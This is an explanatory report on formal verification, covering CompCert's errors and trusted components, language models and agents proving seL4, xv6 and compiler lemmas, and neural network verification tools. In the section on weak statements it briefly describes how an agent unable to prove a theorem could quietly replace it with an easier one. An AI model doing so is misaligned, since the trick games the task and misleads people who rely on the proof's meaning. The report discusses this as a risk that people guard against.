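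The current manual reports similar results on a 64-bit Arm processor. CompCert's code generally runs twice as fast as unoptimised GCC code and about 10% slower than code from GCC 11 at optimisation level 1. It does worse on programs with many matrix computations, because CompCert doesn't yet optimise loops. The manual gives no average for level 2, which developers normally use to build seL4. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* reports that developers adapted seL4 to compile with CompCert, but the resulting kernel was too slow.

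## Errors found in CompCert and the parts that must still be trusted

CompCert has produced wrong code despite its proof. The proof covers the translation from a parsed C program to abstract assembly instructions. The errors researchers have traced came from code that runs before or after this translation, or from mistakes in how the proof describes C and the processor.

### Random testing with Csmith

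Yang, Chen and colleagues at the University of Utah wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs, and used it for three years to look for compiler bugs. They tested CompCert and ten other compilers (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011).

Csmith builds each program piece by piece, picking at random from the constructs that C's grammar allows at each point, such as a loop or an assignment. It then checks whether the new piece could make the program do something that C leaves undefined, and discards the piece if so. The 1999 C standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour. If a test program overflowed a signed integer, for example, two correct compilers could produce different results, and the difference would not point to a bug. Where undefined behaviour can't be ruled out in advance, Csmith adds checks to the program, such as one that forces an array index into range.

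Every program ends by printing a checksum, a number calculated from the final values of its global variables. Yang and colleagues compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the checksums. If one compiler's checksum differed from the majority's, that compiler was probably wrong. This method misses any error that all the compilers share, but they never saw even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output.

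"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, another widely used open-source compiler. All 11 compilers tested crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others. At least 49 of the GCC bugs and 75 of the LLVM bugs were in the middle of the compiler, where most optimisation happens. The most common cause was a faulty check of whether an optimisation was safe. For example, one version of LLVM simplified `(x==0)||(x<-3)` to `x<-3`, which gives the wrong answer when `x` is 0. The simplification is valid only if the first constant is smaller than the second. LLVM wrongly concluded that 0 was smaller than −3 because it compared them as unsigned numbers, which turns −3 into a very large positive number. In CompCert, the simulation proof for a pass with this mistake would fail, because the program gives different results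 before and after the pass.

Csmith found six silent wrong-code errors in CompCert's front end, which had no proof at the time. One affected this function:

```c
int bar(unsigned x) { return -1 <= (1 && x); }
```

The expression `1 && x` is a signed integer equal to 0 or 1, so −1 is always smaller and the function should return 1. Code compiled by CompCert 1.6 for PowerPC returned 0 because it compared the values as unsigned integers. Partly in response to these reports, Leroy extended the proof to cover C's implicit conversions between integer types.

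Two other bugs appeared at the opposite end of the compiler. CompCert tried to reserve 44,432 bytes of stack with an instruction whose signed 16-bit field cannot hold that number. The developers had left this limit out of the proof's description of the PowerPC processor because they expected the assembler to reject numbers that were too large. It did, so no faulty program resulted.

By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, after about six CPU-years of testing. Csmith also found none of the middle-end bugs in CompCert that it found in all the other compilers. This is good evidence that the proof kept errors out of the optimiser. CompCert's simplicity alone is a poor explanation. It does optimise less than GCC and LLVM, which leaves fewer places for mistakes, but TCC, a much simpler compiler that doesn't optimise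 across statements, had far more bugs than both.

The six CPU-years of testing are weaker evidence about the unproved parts, because the developers had already fixed the errors that Csmith found there. Testing and repair can also make errors rare without a proof. In a separate experiment with a million random programs, LLVM 2.8 had a wrong-code rate of about 0.0002%, after its developers had fixed dozens of bugs that Csmith had found. Csmith's programs contained no floating-point numbers, strings, unions, recursion, function pointers or dynamically allocated memory, so the tests couldn't reveal errors in compiling those features.

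### The proof checker, extraction and axioms

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, by David Monniaux and Sylvain Boulmé, audits the places where a mistake could lead CompCert to generate wrong code. It covers the official releases and two extended versions. One of these, CompCert-KVX, adds optimisations and support for a processor made by Kalray.

The audit starts with Rocq itself, whose developers have found an average of one critical bug a year. Such a bug could let someone prove a false statement. One involved data types with more than 255 alternatives. Monniaux and Boulmé think such a bug is very unlikely to affect CompCert, because a developer would have to trigger it by accident in code that looks harmless, and the resulting bad optimisation would have to go wrong so rarely that tests missed it. According to CompCert's news page, users have also been able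 to recheck the whole proof with a separate program, `coqchk`, since 2019.

Rocq's extractor, the tool that translates the compiler into OCaml (the current form of Caml), is also unproved. OCaml normally rejects a program that confuses one type of data with another, but Rocq's types are richer than OCaml's, so the extractor sometimes has to bypass this check. CompCert may be the only major project that relies on the extractor, so few other users would notice a mistake in it. Monniaux and Boulmé know of no extraction bug that made CompCert miscompile anything, and the bugs they do know of produce programs that OCaml rejects.

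The proof also uses axioms, statements that Rocq accepts without proof. Three are general principles of logic, such as "every statement is either true or false", and logicians have shown that adding them creates no contradiction. Other axioms stand for functions written in OCaml, such as the register-allocation heuristic. These need more care because a function in Rocq always returns the same result for the same argument, and an OCaml function may not. For example, an OCaml function that counts its own calls could return 1 the first time and 2 the second. Rocq would still accept a proof that the two results are equal, and the running compiler could then reach a case that the proof had ruled out.

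CompCert's register allocator keeps some data from one call to the next. This could cause a problem only if CompCert ran the allocator twice on the same function and relied on the two answers being equal. Monniaux and Boulmé think this unlikely, though they can't exclude it. They found no bug caused by extraction or by axioms for external functions. They think academic researchers put a lot of effort into removing these two risks, while most of CompCert's actual errors are elsewhere.

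### From program text to C semantics

Before the proved passes begin, an external preprocessor expands macros and inserts header files. CompCert then splits the text into symbols, parses it, and simplifies and annotates the result in a step called elaboration. Elaboration has no proof, and two of the errors in the audit were there. One of them affected programs like this:

```c
char name[] = {7, 8};
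int main(void) {
  char name[] = {5, 6, 7, 8, 9}, copy[sizeof(name)];
  return sizeof(copy);
}
```

Under the C standard, `name` in `sizeof(name)` refers to the five-element array declared just before it on the same line. CompCert used the two-element array declared outside the function, so this program would have returned 2 instead of 5.

The formal semantics of C can also be wrong, or at least different from what programmers expect. CompCert's semantics assume that `malloc`, the library function that reserves memory, always succeeds. Real programs check whether it has failed, and an optimisation proved correct under that assumption could in theory delete the check. Monniaux and Boulmé know of no optimisation in CompCert that does so.

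### Three errors in the last steps

Most of the bugs the audit found were in the final part of the compiler. The proved passes produce assembly instructions as a data structure. Some of these are pseudo-instructions, each standing for a sequence of real ones. Unproved OCaml code expands the pseudo-instructions and prints all the instructions as text for the assembler.

The expansion was left unproved partly because CompCert's memory model treats every variable as a separate block. On a real processor, the stack is a continuous stretch of memory, and a function reserves its share by moving a pointer. The model can't easily express this.

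One CompCert pseudo-instruction copies a block of memory. Programmers can request it directly, and CompCert also uses it to copy C structures. Suppose it copies 16 bytes from the address in register R1 to the address in R2, 8 bytes at a time. It expands into instructions that load the first 8 bytes into a scratch register, store them, and then do the same with the next 8. If R1 were the scratch register, the first load would overwrite the source address with data, and the second load would read from the wrong address.

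The expansion code therefore has to test which registers coincide. That test was wrong for 32-bit Arm, 64-bit Arm, PowerPC and RISC-V. Programs compiled, assembled and linked without error messages but contained incorrect code. A different fault in the same pseudo-instruction on 64-bit Arm did less harm because the assembler rejected the addresses it produced.

CompCert printed some fused multiply-add instructions, which calculate *a* × *b* + *c* in one step, with their arguments in the wrong order. With *a* = 2, *b* = 3 and *c* = 4, the answer should be 10, but exchanging *a* and *c* gives 14. The assembler could not detect the error because the printed instruction was still valid.

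The printing code has a separate case for each instruction, so a mistake in one case affects only programs that use that instruction. CompCert generates these multiply-adds only when the programmer explicitly asks for them, so the bug went unnoticed. CompCert-KVX had a similar bug that printed "nand" as "and". Its developers found it by compiling random programs.

CompCert's Rocq specification lists the registers that each pseudo-instruction clobbers, or overwrites. The OCaml code that expands each pseudo-instruction is in a separate file and must agree with this list, but the proof doesn't check that it does. On both versions of Arm and on RISC-V, the specification left out some clobbered registers. This apparently never led to wrong code, because CompCert didn't keep lasting data in those registers.

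A later improvement to the compiler could have changed that. When one function calls another, the processor stores the return address in a register. A function that makes further calls must save this address to memory, since the next call will overwrite the register. A function that makes no calls doesn't need this step, so many compilers skip it to make such functions faster. CompCert does this only partially, and only on PowerPC.

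If someone had added this optimisation for RISC-V or 64-bit Arm, the proof would have had to show that nothing in the function overwrites the register holding the return address. Some pseudo-instructions used that register as scratch space, but the specification didn't list it as overwritten, so Rocq would have accepted the proof. A function containing one of these pseudo-instructions would have returned to the wrong place.

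CompCert-KVX had a comparable error in its description of the Kalray processor, which can load from memory speculatively and get 0 if the address is invalid. In the specification, such a load returned 0 for every address that is invalid in C. But an address just past the end of a C array may be valid for the processor, which then returns whatever is stored there. The proofs could also be completed with this incorrect specification, which the developers later corrected.

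These errors resemble the cache fault in seL4, where the proof assumed that an operation outside it would behave as described. Monniaux and Boulmé suggest moving more decisions into proved code. For example, each way of copying memory could have its own pseudo-instruction with fixed scratch registers. Proved code would choose between them, and the unproved part would only have to print one known sequence. Monniaux and Boulmé also recommend systematically testing every printed instruction, which is ordinary software engineering.

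### Gaps that later versions narrowed

The developers have gradually extended the proof towards the source text. The news page of CompCert gives these dates:

| Release | Date | Newly covered by the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1.11 | July 2012 | Floating-point arithmetic |
| 2.3 | May 2014 | Parser |
| 2.5 | June 2015 | Type checker |
| 2.7 | June 2016 | Compiling files separately and linking them |
| 3.10 | November 2021 | Bit fields |

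Some of these additions have gaps of their own. The verified parser depends on an unverified "pre-parser", which determines whether a name refers to a type or a variable. The memory model is also too coarse for bit fields, which pack several small values into one machine word. If a program writes to one bit field in an uninitialised word, the semantics can treat the whole word as undefined, including the bits just set. A proved pass could then legally replace the value with an arbitrary one. Monniaux and Boulmé know of no pass that does this, but removing the risk would require a model that tracks individual bits.

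The research project CompCertELF extended CompCert with a verified assembler for x86 processors and a verified linker for part of ELF, a common format for compiled files. Standard CompCert still needs an external assembler and linker, according to AbsInt's *Formally verified compilation*. AbsInt sells an optional tool, Valex, that checks their output. It compares CompCert's abstract assembly code with the instructions in the finished program, and checks that variables have the right sizes, initial values and locations.

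Like the binary check for seL4, Valex works on the program after linking. Such a comparison should catch a multiply-add with its arguments swapped, but not a specification that omits a clobbered register, because the linked program would contain exactly the instructions CompCert chose.

The proof of separate compilation doesn't cover code from other compilers, although most programs use libraries built with one. The library and the code that CompCert compiles must follow the same calling convention, the rules for passing data between functions. Suppose a library passes the 32-bit number 5 in a 64-bit register and leaves arbitrary bits in the upper half. If CompCert's code relies on those bits being zero, it may read a huge number instead of 5. The CompCert manual lists known differences from other compilers' conventions, but people wrote this list by hand, without a formal analysis.

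### Bug fixes from 2023 to 2026

The errors fixed in recent releases follow the same pattern. According to NewReleases, a site that republishes release notes, release 3.14 from May 2024 corrected a wrong instruction for reserving stack space on x86 under Windows, a misprinted register name on Arm, and another distance that was too large for its instruction. In April 2025, AbsInt's *CompCert Release 25.04* (2025) fixed a bug that made the compiler stop on Arm functions with many floating-point arguments.

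NewReleases' *CompCert 3.17* lists the fixes in the February 2026 release, including several in the front end. One concerns `switch` statements, which compare a value with a list of cases. C requires the compiler to convert each case to the type of the value. If the value is a 32-bit unsigned number, `case -1` should match 4,294,967,295, and a program compiled without the conversion can take the wrong branch. The release also corrects minor errors in calculations done during compilation and stops CompCert from generating unsupported addressing modes on 64-bit Arm.

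These entries include no report of a false theorem in the proof. Some don't indicate whether a fault produced wrong code or only an error message, so the entries can't be used to calculate a miscompilation rate.

### Qualification for nuclear and aviation use

In safety-critical industries, a company must show an assessor that its tools are reliable enough for the job, a process called qualification. Because compilers can introduce errors, many safety standards also require costly extra checks on the compiled program, as SafeTRANS notes in an abstract for a talk by AbsInt.

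The German engine maker MTU Friedrichshafen qualified CompCert in 2017 for a nuclear project under IEC 60880, a standard for safety software in nuclear plants (Kästner, Barrho and colleagues, *CompCert*, 2018). MTU had previously used a conventional compiler with a long record of reliable use, and it calculated that its worst-case processor load was about 28% lower with CompCert. MTU also restricts how its programmers write C. According to AbsInt's *User story*, they work mostly with integers, convert between types as little as possible, and avoid unions and bit fields. These rules help programs avoid some of the features that CompCert's front end has handled incorrectly.

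Aviation took longer. Airbus engineers were already evaluating the compiler in 2012, when *Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software*, by Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues, reported the results. CompCert did not qualify for a computer on the ATR 42 and ATR 72, two regional passenger aircraft, until the beginning of 2026. According to AbsInt's announcement, published as Aerospace Innovations' *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation*, this was the first time developers of critical avionics software could claim certification credit for using a compiler. Such credit lets them omit, reduce or automate some of the work that DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, would otherwise require.

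The saving is that engineers who have formally verified the source code can use that result in place of some tests showing that the executable meets its detailed requirements and handles abnormal inputs. The announcement doesn't give the number of tests this removed for the ATR computer, or compare the saving with the work of qualification, which the CompCert project calls "a huge effort".

The compiler also needs testing. In 2018, AbsInt added tests derived from SuperTest, a commercial test suite for C compilers, to the package it sells to companies seeking qualification. AbsInt (2018) did not expect these tests to find bugs in the verified implementation. They check that the formal semantics of C used in the proof match the actual language, and safety standards require testing in any case.

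## Language models writing proofs for seL4 and similar systems

People wrote the original seL4 and CompCert proofs by typing commands into a proof assistant, reading its response and trying again. A language model, which is a neural network trained to predict text, can work the same way. The proof assistant's checker rejects a model's faulty proofs just as it rejects a person's, but, as Donaldson points out, it can't catch a mistake in the theorem's statement or definitions.

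### How a model proves a lemma

Ahn, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *PROMISE*, describe a system of that name that proves seL4 lemmas in a loop:

1. Isabelle reports the proof state, which consists of the goals that remain and the assumptions available.
2. PROMISE searches existing seL4 proofs for similar states and lists the lemmas and definitions that the model may use.
3. The model receives all this and suggests about a dozen next steps.
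4. Isabelle runs each suggestion. PROMISE discards the ones that fail, mentions the errors in later requests, and continues from the most promising new states.
5. When no goals remain, Isabelle checks the whole file again.

One lemma that PROMISE proved, `akernel_invs`, says roughly that every kernel call preserves the kernel's invariants. Its human proof has two lines:

```
unfolding call_kernel_def
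by (wpsimp wp: activate_invs simp: active_from_running)
```

The first line replaces the kernel call with its definition. The second works backwards through the code, from the required result to the condition that must hold beforehand. For example, if `x` must be 5 after `x = y + 1`, then `y` must be 4 before it. The proof is short because people had already proved lemmas about the parts of the call.

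PROMISE also had a very close precedent, `akernel_invs_det_ext`, which its search found. That lemma's statement differs from the target's only in a type, and its proof is the same two lines. Ahn and colleagues excluded the target lemma's own proof from the search, but not near-copies of it. Reusing such precedents is useful in practice, but it is little evidence of how well a model would do on a new kind of kernel.

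### Success rates on seL4 lemmas

Two other groups further trained (fine-tuned) small models on existing seL4 proofs. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoReal, whose model writes a complete proof without seeing the intermediate states. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches step by step, as PROMISE does. When the search fails, the system calls Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that passes goals to automatic solvers.

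| Experiment | Model | Lemmas tested | Budget per lemma | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 660, from one file in each of ten parts of the proof | up to 256 complete proofs | 341 (52%) |
| He and colleagues | Mistral, 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 2,859, partly from sections kept out of training | 128 suggestions per proof state | 2,167 (76%) |
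| Ahn and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 200, from five parts of the development | about 30 requests on average | 125 (63%) |
| Ahn and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | the same 200 | about 30 requests on average | 102 (51%) |

He et al. report proving 77.6% of lemmas, but their counts of 2,167 proved and 692 unproved give 75.8%. The systems can't be ranked by their success rates, because each group chose different lemmas and gave its model different help.

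AutoReal received the most help. For each lemma, Zhang and colleagues supplied the definitions and earlier lemmas that the human proof had used. On 105 lemmas about invariants, the fine-tuned model proved 57 with this information and 24 without it. A person proving a new lemma has to work out which earlier results are relevant and often has to prove some of them first. The number of attempts mattered less. AutoReal proved 37% of the 660 lemmas with 5 attempts each, 46% with 64 and 52% with 256.

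Most of the successes were short proofs. AutoReal's 341 proofs contain 670 steps, or about two each. The system built by He and colleagues proved about 20% of the 393 lemmas whose human proofs have more than 10 lines. Across its test sets, the lemmas it proved account for 36% of the human-written proof lines. That share measures the work saved better than the success rate does, because effort on seL4 grew roughly in proportion to proof length. Sledgehammer alone, which needs no language model, proved 40% of the lemmas, and these account for 15% of the lines.

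He and colleagues also estimate that their system would save 71% of expert effort. They gave it the opening lines of each human proof and measured how many it needed before it could finish the rest. No proof engineers took part, so the figure measures lines of proof rather than working time. The time saved may be smaller, because someone who has written the first half of a proof may already have done most of the thinking.

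All three experiments used models that were small or outdated by 2026, and none gives a success rate for a model released that year. The software around the model also has a large effect on the success rate. On a sample of 200 lemmas, the general-purpose model DeepSeek v3.2 proved 5.5% by itself, but 52% when He and colleagues combined it with step-by-step search, similar proofs and Sledgehammer. Their fine-tuned model reached 70%.

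### Exchanging two capabilities

He and colleagues also tried two stronger models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, on a single lemma, `cap_swap_valid_objs`, about a kernel operation that exchanges the capabilities in two slots. The lemma is that if no kernel object contains a dangling pointer, and each capability is valid in the slot it is about to enter, there will still be no dangling pointers after the exchange. The seL4 proof contains thousands of small results like this one, each showing that one operation preserves one invariant.

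The human proof has three steps. The first unfolds the definition of the exchange. The second repeats the commands `wp` and `simp` until nothing is left to prove. `wp` works backwards through the code using an earlier lemma about storing a capability, and `simp` simplifies the remaining conditions. The third marks the proof as complete.

Both models wrote proof attempts in the right style and used some of the right commands, but both misused `wp` and cited lemmas that don't exist, such as `hoare_seq_ext`. He and colleagues sent Isabelle's error messages back to the models for several rounds, but the new attempts also failed.

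Their own system made the same kind of mistake. It tried 7.77 million steps on the 241 lemmas it failed to prove in one test set. Isabelle rejected 70% of these steps with an error, and 60% of the rejected steps referred to a fact that was not available. This weakness may be fairly easy to reduce, because a model that can search the project's files can look up the real names. Neither Gemini nor GPT-5.1 had web access in the test, and one lemma is too few to judge them by.

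A proof that Isabelle accepts can still be awkward to maintain. The human proof of `hv_inv_ex`, a lemma about memory faults, is a single command that relies on lemmas written for the purpose. The system built by He et al. didn't use those lemmas and produced a 29-step proof. A change to the kernel could break any of those steps.

### Agents and whole programs

An agent is a language model with tools to search a project, edit its files and run the proof assistant repeatedly. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an early account from the verification company Galois, reports that the agent Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps but needed a person to manage the project. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, from the developers of F\*, a language for writing programs and proofs together, dates the main improvement in agents to late 2025. It reports that agents can now write hundreds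 of thousands of lines of programs and proofs.

*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes using Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 to verify one pass of CertiCoq, a compiler for programs written in Rocq's language. The pass names every intermediate result, so `f(g(x))` becomes `y = g(x)` followed by `f(y)`. People guided the agent and reviewed its work but wrote none of the proof. The agent produced about 7,800 lines during a project of about 96 hours. Human experts had needed several months to write the 5,300-line proof of a related pass.

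The agent had that earlier proof as a template but still had to adapt the argument. It found that one part of the older method would not carry over and proved this with a counterexample. The resulting theorem covers only programs that finish, whereas CompCert's also covers programs that run forever. Wang and colleagues' port of CompCert to Lean likewise started from a complete human proof, so neither project shows what agents can do without one.

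In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel, without a template for the system as a whole. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly and was not designed for verification. The work took 102 days, including the development of a new framework for reasoning about hardware. It uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel, and one in the standard formal model of RISC-V processors.

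The xv6 proof goes further than seL4's in several respects. It starts from the bytes of the compiled kernel, so it doesn't rely on the compiler or linker. It also covers boot code, assembly, address translation, devices that write directly to memory, and several processor cores running the kernel at once. The proof had to deal with concurrency and shared, changeable memory, which existing Rocq benchmarks for AI provers almost entirely leave out, according to *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026).

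Its main theorem restricts what can appear on the console. If a user types `echo hello world`, the system may print only `hello world` or one of a list of error messages. The theorem covers several other commands and allows for power failures at any moment. But it doesn't guarantee that the system will ever respond, or that one process can't obtain another's confidential data. The seL4 proofs show that every system call finishes and, for some configurations, that confidentiality holds.

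The xv6 proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for each line of the kernel, compared with 27 for each verified line in seL4's 2009 proof. The xv6 ratio is somewhat inflated because the proof also covers a few user programs outside the kernel's line count. The project produced nearly 16,000 lines of proof a day, about as many as the seL4 team wrote per person-year. This doesn't mean that it achieved as much each day, because agents may write much longer proofs than people do, and the xv6 proof works at a much finer level of detail.

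### Finding invariants

Benchmarks give the model a finished statement to prove. In a new project, people first have to find which statements are true and useful. Invariants are statements of this kind, and most of the effort on seL4's first refinement went into them.

The linked list from the start of this report shows why invariants are difficult to find. A programmer might propose the invariant that `size` is never negative. This is true of every list the program can build, but it is too weak for a proof. A state with one node and a `size` of 0 satisfies it, and removing the node would then set `size` to −1. The program never reaches that state, but the proof can't use that fact unless the invariant rules the state out. The stronger invariant that `size` equals the number of nodes rules it out.

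A proof assistant rejects the weaker invariant when somebody tries to prove that `remove` preserves it. A model can therefore guess invariants as freely as it guesses proof steps, because a bad guess only wastes time. Before language models, Donaldson's GPUVerify, a tool for checking programs that run on graphics processors, guessed many invariants from fixed rules and discarded any it could not prove. Its users were stuck when the rules failed to produce the right invariant, but a language model is not limited to a fixed set of rules.

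The xv6 project gives the best evidence that agents can help with this work, since its proof needed invariants for a whole kernel. Claude Code helped write both the proofs and the intermediate specifications, which describe what each part of the kernel does. But Kaashoek and Zeldovich planned the framework in detail and were heavily involved in designing its layers and intermediate specifications. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. The project therefore doesn't show that an agent could have found the proof's structure by itself.

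*AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) describes a similar but smaller case. CertiGC is a verified garbage collector, a program that finds and reuses memory that other programs no longer need. The agent Codex helped repair its invariants and complete its proofs. The paper describes Codex as a collaborator in maintaining the proof rather than an autonomous prover, and recommends that people review the meaning of the definitions while the checker tests each small edit.

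### Statements that are too weak

A bad specification is more dangerous than a bad invariant. If the specification is too weak, the checker can accept a proof that a faulty program satisfies it.

This can happen when software generates specifications automatically. *Pre-QED* (2026) discusses OSS-Verify, which derives specifications from fuzz harnesses, short programs that developers write to test a library with random inputs. Each harness calls the library's functions in a fixed order. Suppose a harness for the linked list adds one item and then removes it. A proof based on this harness would cover every item, but not the removal of a node from the middle of a longer list. The proof would be valid, but the code could still relink the neighbouring nodes incorrectly.

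A theorem can also be vacuous, or true for a reason that makes it useless. If its assumptions contradict each other, no execution satisfies them all, and any conclusion follows. The xv6 theorem carries a milder risk, because a kernel that never prints anything would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that anyone can run xv6 in an emulator and see that it prints output. This test rules out a silent kernel, but a long specification might still be too weak in other ways.

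Some projects now let models draft the theorem statements too. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, an account by the company Succinct of its own work on a cryptographic protocol, says that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 wrote the statements and key definitions as well as the proofs. Succinct told the agents never to change a definition or statement without explicit instructions. Without such a rule, an agent that can't prove a theorem could replace it with an easier one. The original statements could still be wrong, so a person has to compare them with what the protocol should do.

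### How far the cost could fall

The seL4 effort figures give a rough way to test the claim that AI will make proof cheap. Specifications, tools and proofs took 20.5 person-years. The table shows how much of this models could have saved at most, depending on which tasks they took over:

| Work that models take over | Person-years saved at most | Share of 20.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Proving lemmas that people have already stated | 4.6 to 11 | 22% to 54% |
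| The same, plus finding the invariants | 11 | 54% |
| The same, plus building frameworks, tools and libraries | 20 | 98% |

The first row is a range because the seL4 team didn't record how much of its work on invariants went into finding them and how much into proving them. The benchmark results suggest smaller savings than the table allows. He and colleagues' system completed 36% of the proof lines in its test sets. If models had completed the same share of the two refinement proofs, they would have saved about 4 person-years, or a fifth of the total.

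The xv6 project suggests much larger savings in labor. If both authors had worked on nothing else for all 102 days, they would have spent about 0.6 person-years, less than 3% of the 20.5 spent on seL4, although the two theorems differ. Both had helped to verify a file system about a decade earlier, and they could build on an existing logic for concurrent programs and model of the processor. A team without these advantages would probably need longer. The estimate also leaves out the cost of running the agents.

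The only computing price from the seL4 experiments is about $4.10 per lemma, which He and colleagues paid when they ran their search with a commercial model. At that price, one attempt at each of the 29,125 seL4 lemmas in their dataset would cost about $119,000, less than the $139,000 cost of one person-year implied by the seL4 team's figures. Many of those attempts would fail, and the price doesn't apply to agents that work on one system for months.

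These results also differ in how far outsiders can check them. The paper by He and colleagues has been peer reviewed, while the AutoReal, PROMISE and xv6 papers are preprints. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have published their whole proof, so anyone can run Rocq on it and confirm the theorem without trusting them or the agents. Outsiders cannot check the 102 days this way, or the 96 hours that Paraskevopoulou reports.

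I think the evidence supports the claim that writing proofs now takes much less work for experts who already know what they want to prove. The evidence is much weaker for teams that don't. In the seL4 project, the abstract specification took only 0.3 person-years, partly because the designers could say precisely what each system call should do. Making proofs easier to write would not help much with a program whose purpose nobody can state that precisely.

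## Small neural networks with complete proofs

Nobody can define in logic which grids of pixels show a dog, so a network that recognises dogs has no complete specification. Researchers instead prove narrower properties, many of which limit the outputs over a region of inputs. For example, a proof might show that a network's answer for one photograph stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 1%. This property, called local robustness, can hold even if the answer is wrong. Other proofs concern accuracy over a finite set of inputs whose right answers are easy to define, such as every list of four whole numbers below 64.

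### Interval bounds

A network's units are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the previous layer's values by parameters called weights and adds the products. The function max(0, *t*), known as ReLU, replaces a negative total with zero.

The simplest way to bound a network's output is to calculate the smallest and largest value each unit could take, layer by layer. The largest value of a weighted sum comes from setting each input with a positive weight to its upper limit and each input with a negative weight to its lower limit. The smallest value comes from doing the reverse.

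The following network has two hidden units and is similar to the running example that Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, use to explain their method:

- *h*₁ = max(0, *x*)
- *h*₂ = max(0, −*x*)
- *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

If *x* lies between −1 and 1, each hidden unit lies between 0 and 1, so the interval method puts *y* between 0 and 2. But *y* is the absolute value of *x*, so it never exceeds 1. The interval for *y* is too wide because the method doesn't use the fact that *h*₁ and *h*₂ can't both be positive.

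The error can grow quickly with depth. If the output is changed to *y* = 2(*h*₁ + *h*₂) − 1 and fed into another copy of the same network, then another, the true output stays between −1 and 1 at every stage. The interval method turns an upper limit of *u* on a copy's input into an upper limit of 2*u* + 1 on its output. Starting from 1, the limit is 3 after one copy, 7 after two, 15 after three and 2,047 after ten.

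One remedy is to split the problem into cases. If *x* is at least 0, then *h*₂ is 0, and if *x* is at most 0, then *h*₁ is 0. Intervals give the exact answer in each case. But each copy needs its own split, so ten copies can need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases.

Another remedy is to bound each unit by a straight line instead of a number. For *x* between −1 and 1, *h*₁ is at most (*x* + 1)/2, and *h*₂ is at most (1 − *x*)/2. Adding the two lines cancels *x* and leaves 1, the exact upper limit. In this example, lines work at any depth without splitting. In most networks the resulting bounds are still somewhat loose, so the best current tools combine lines with splitting.

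### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu advises uncrewed aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. An early design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about whether certified aircraft computers had enough memory. Its developers explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers. It takes five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to either side.

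Before 2017, specialised tools could verify only very small networks, for example ones with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Splitting each of the 300 ReLU units in an ACAS Xu network into its two linear cases would produce 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Katz and colleagues avoided most of these with Reluplex, a program that searches for an input that violates the property. It starts with trial values for all the units, some of which may temporarily break the ReLU rule. It then repairs them one at a time, and splits a unit into cases only after repairing it five times. After it had split about 10% of the units, the limits it had calculated often determined which case applied to each of the others. If the search exhausts all the cases without finding a violation, the property holds.

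The table gives some of the results:

| Property | Networks tested | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each | proved for all | 11 hours |
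| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | no answer | not given |

The 35 violations in the second row did not lead to a repair. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the other aircraft is far away, and reviewers later judged this acceptable. The fault was in the property, which was too strict, much as some of the errors that the seL4 proof exposed were in the specification.

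Proving all ten of the tested properties would not establish functional correctness, because they cover only some situations. The old table could have served as a complete specification, but Katz and colleagues report that the networks sometimes give better advice than the table, and a network that always agreed with the table could not improve on it.

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A method that was fast on every such network would also give fast methods for many famous problems for which nobody has found one, such as deciding whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. For any such formula, one can build a ReLU network that can produce a certain output only if such a choice exists, so verifying the network answers the logical question. The theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't show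 that the networks people use are hard to verify.

The ACAS Xu networks have become much easier to verify. Reluplex took days on some properties. In 2026, three tools each settled all 186 standard questions, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

### The 2026 verification competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports these newer results, which come from an annual competition for verification tools. The main track had 3,373 questions in 24 groups. Each question consisted of a network, a property and a time limit, which averaged between 20 seconds and 20 minutes depending on the group. A tool scored 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer.

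The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses straight-line bounds and splitting on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 questions, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows its results on some of the groups:

| Task | Parameters per network | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
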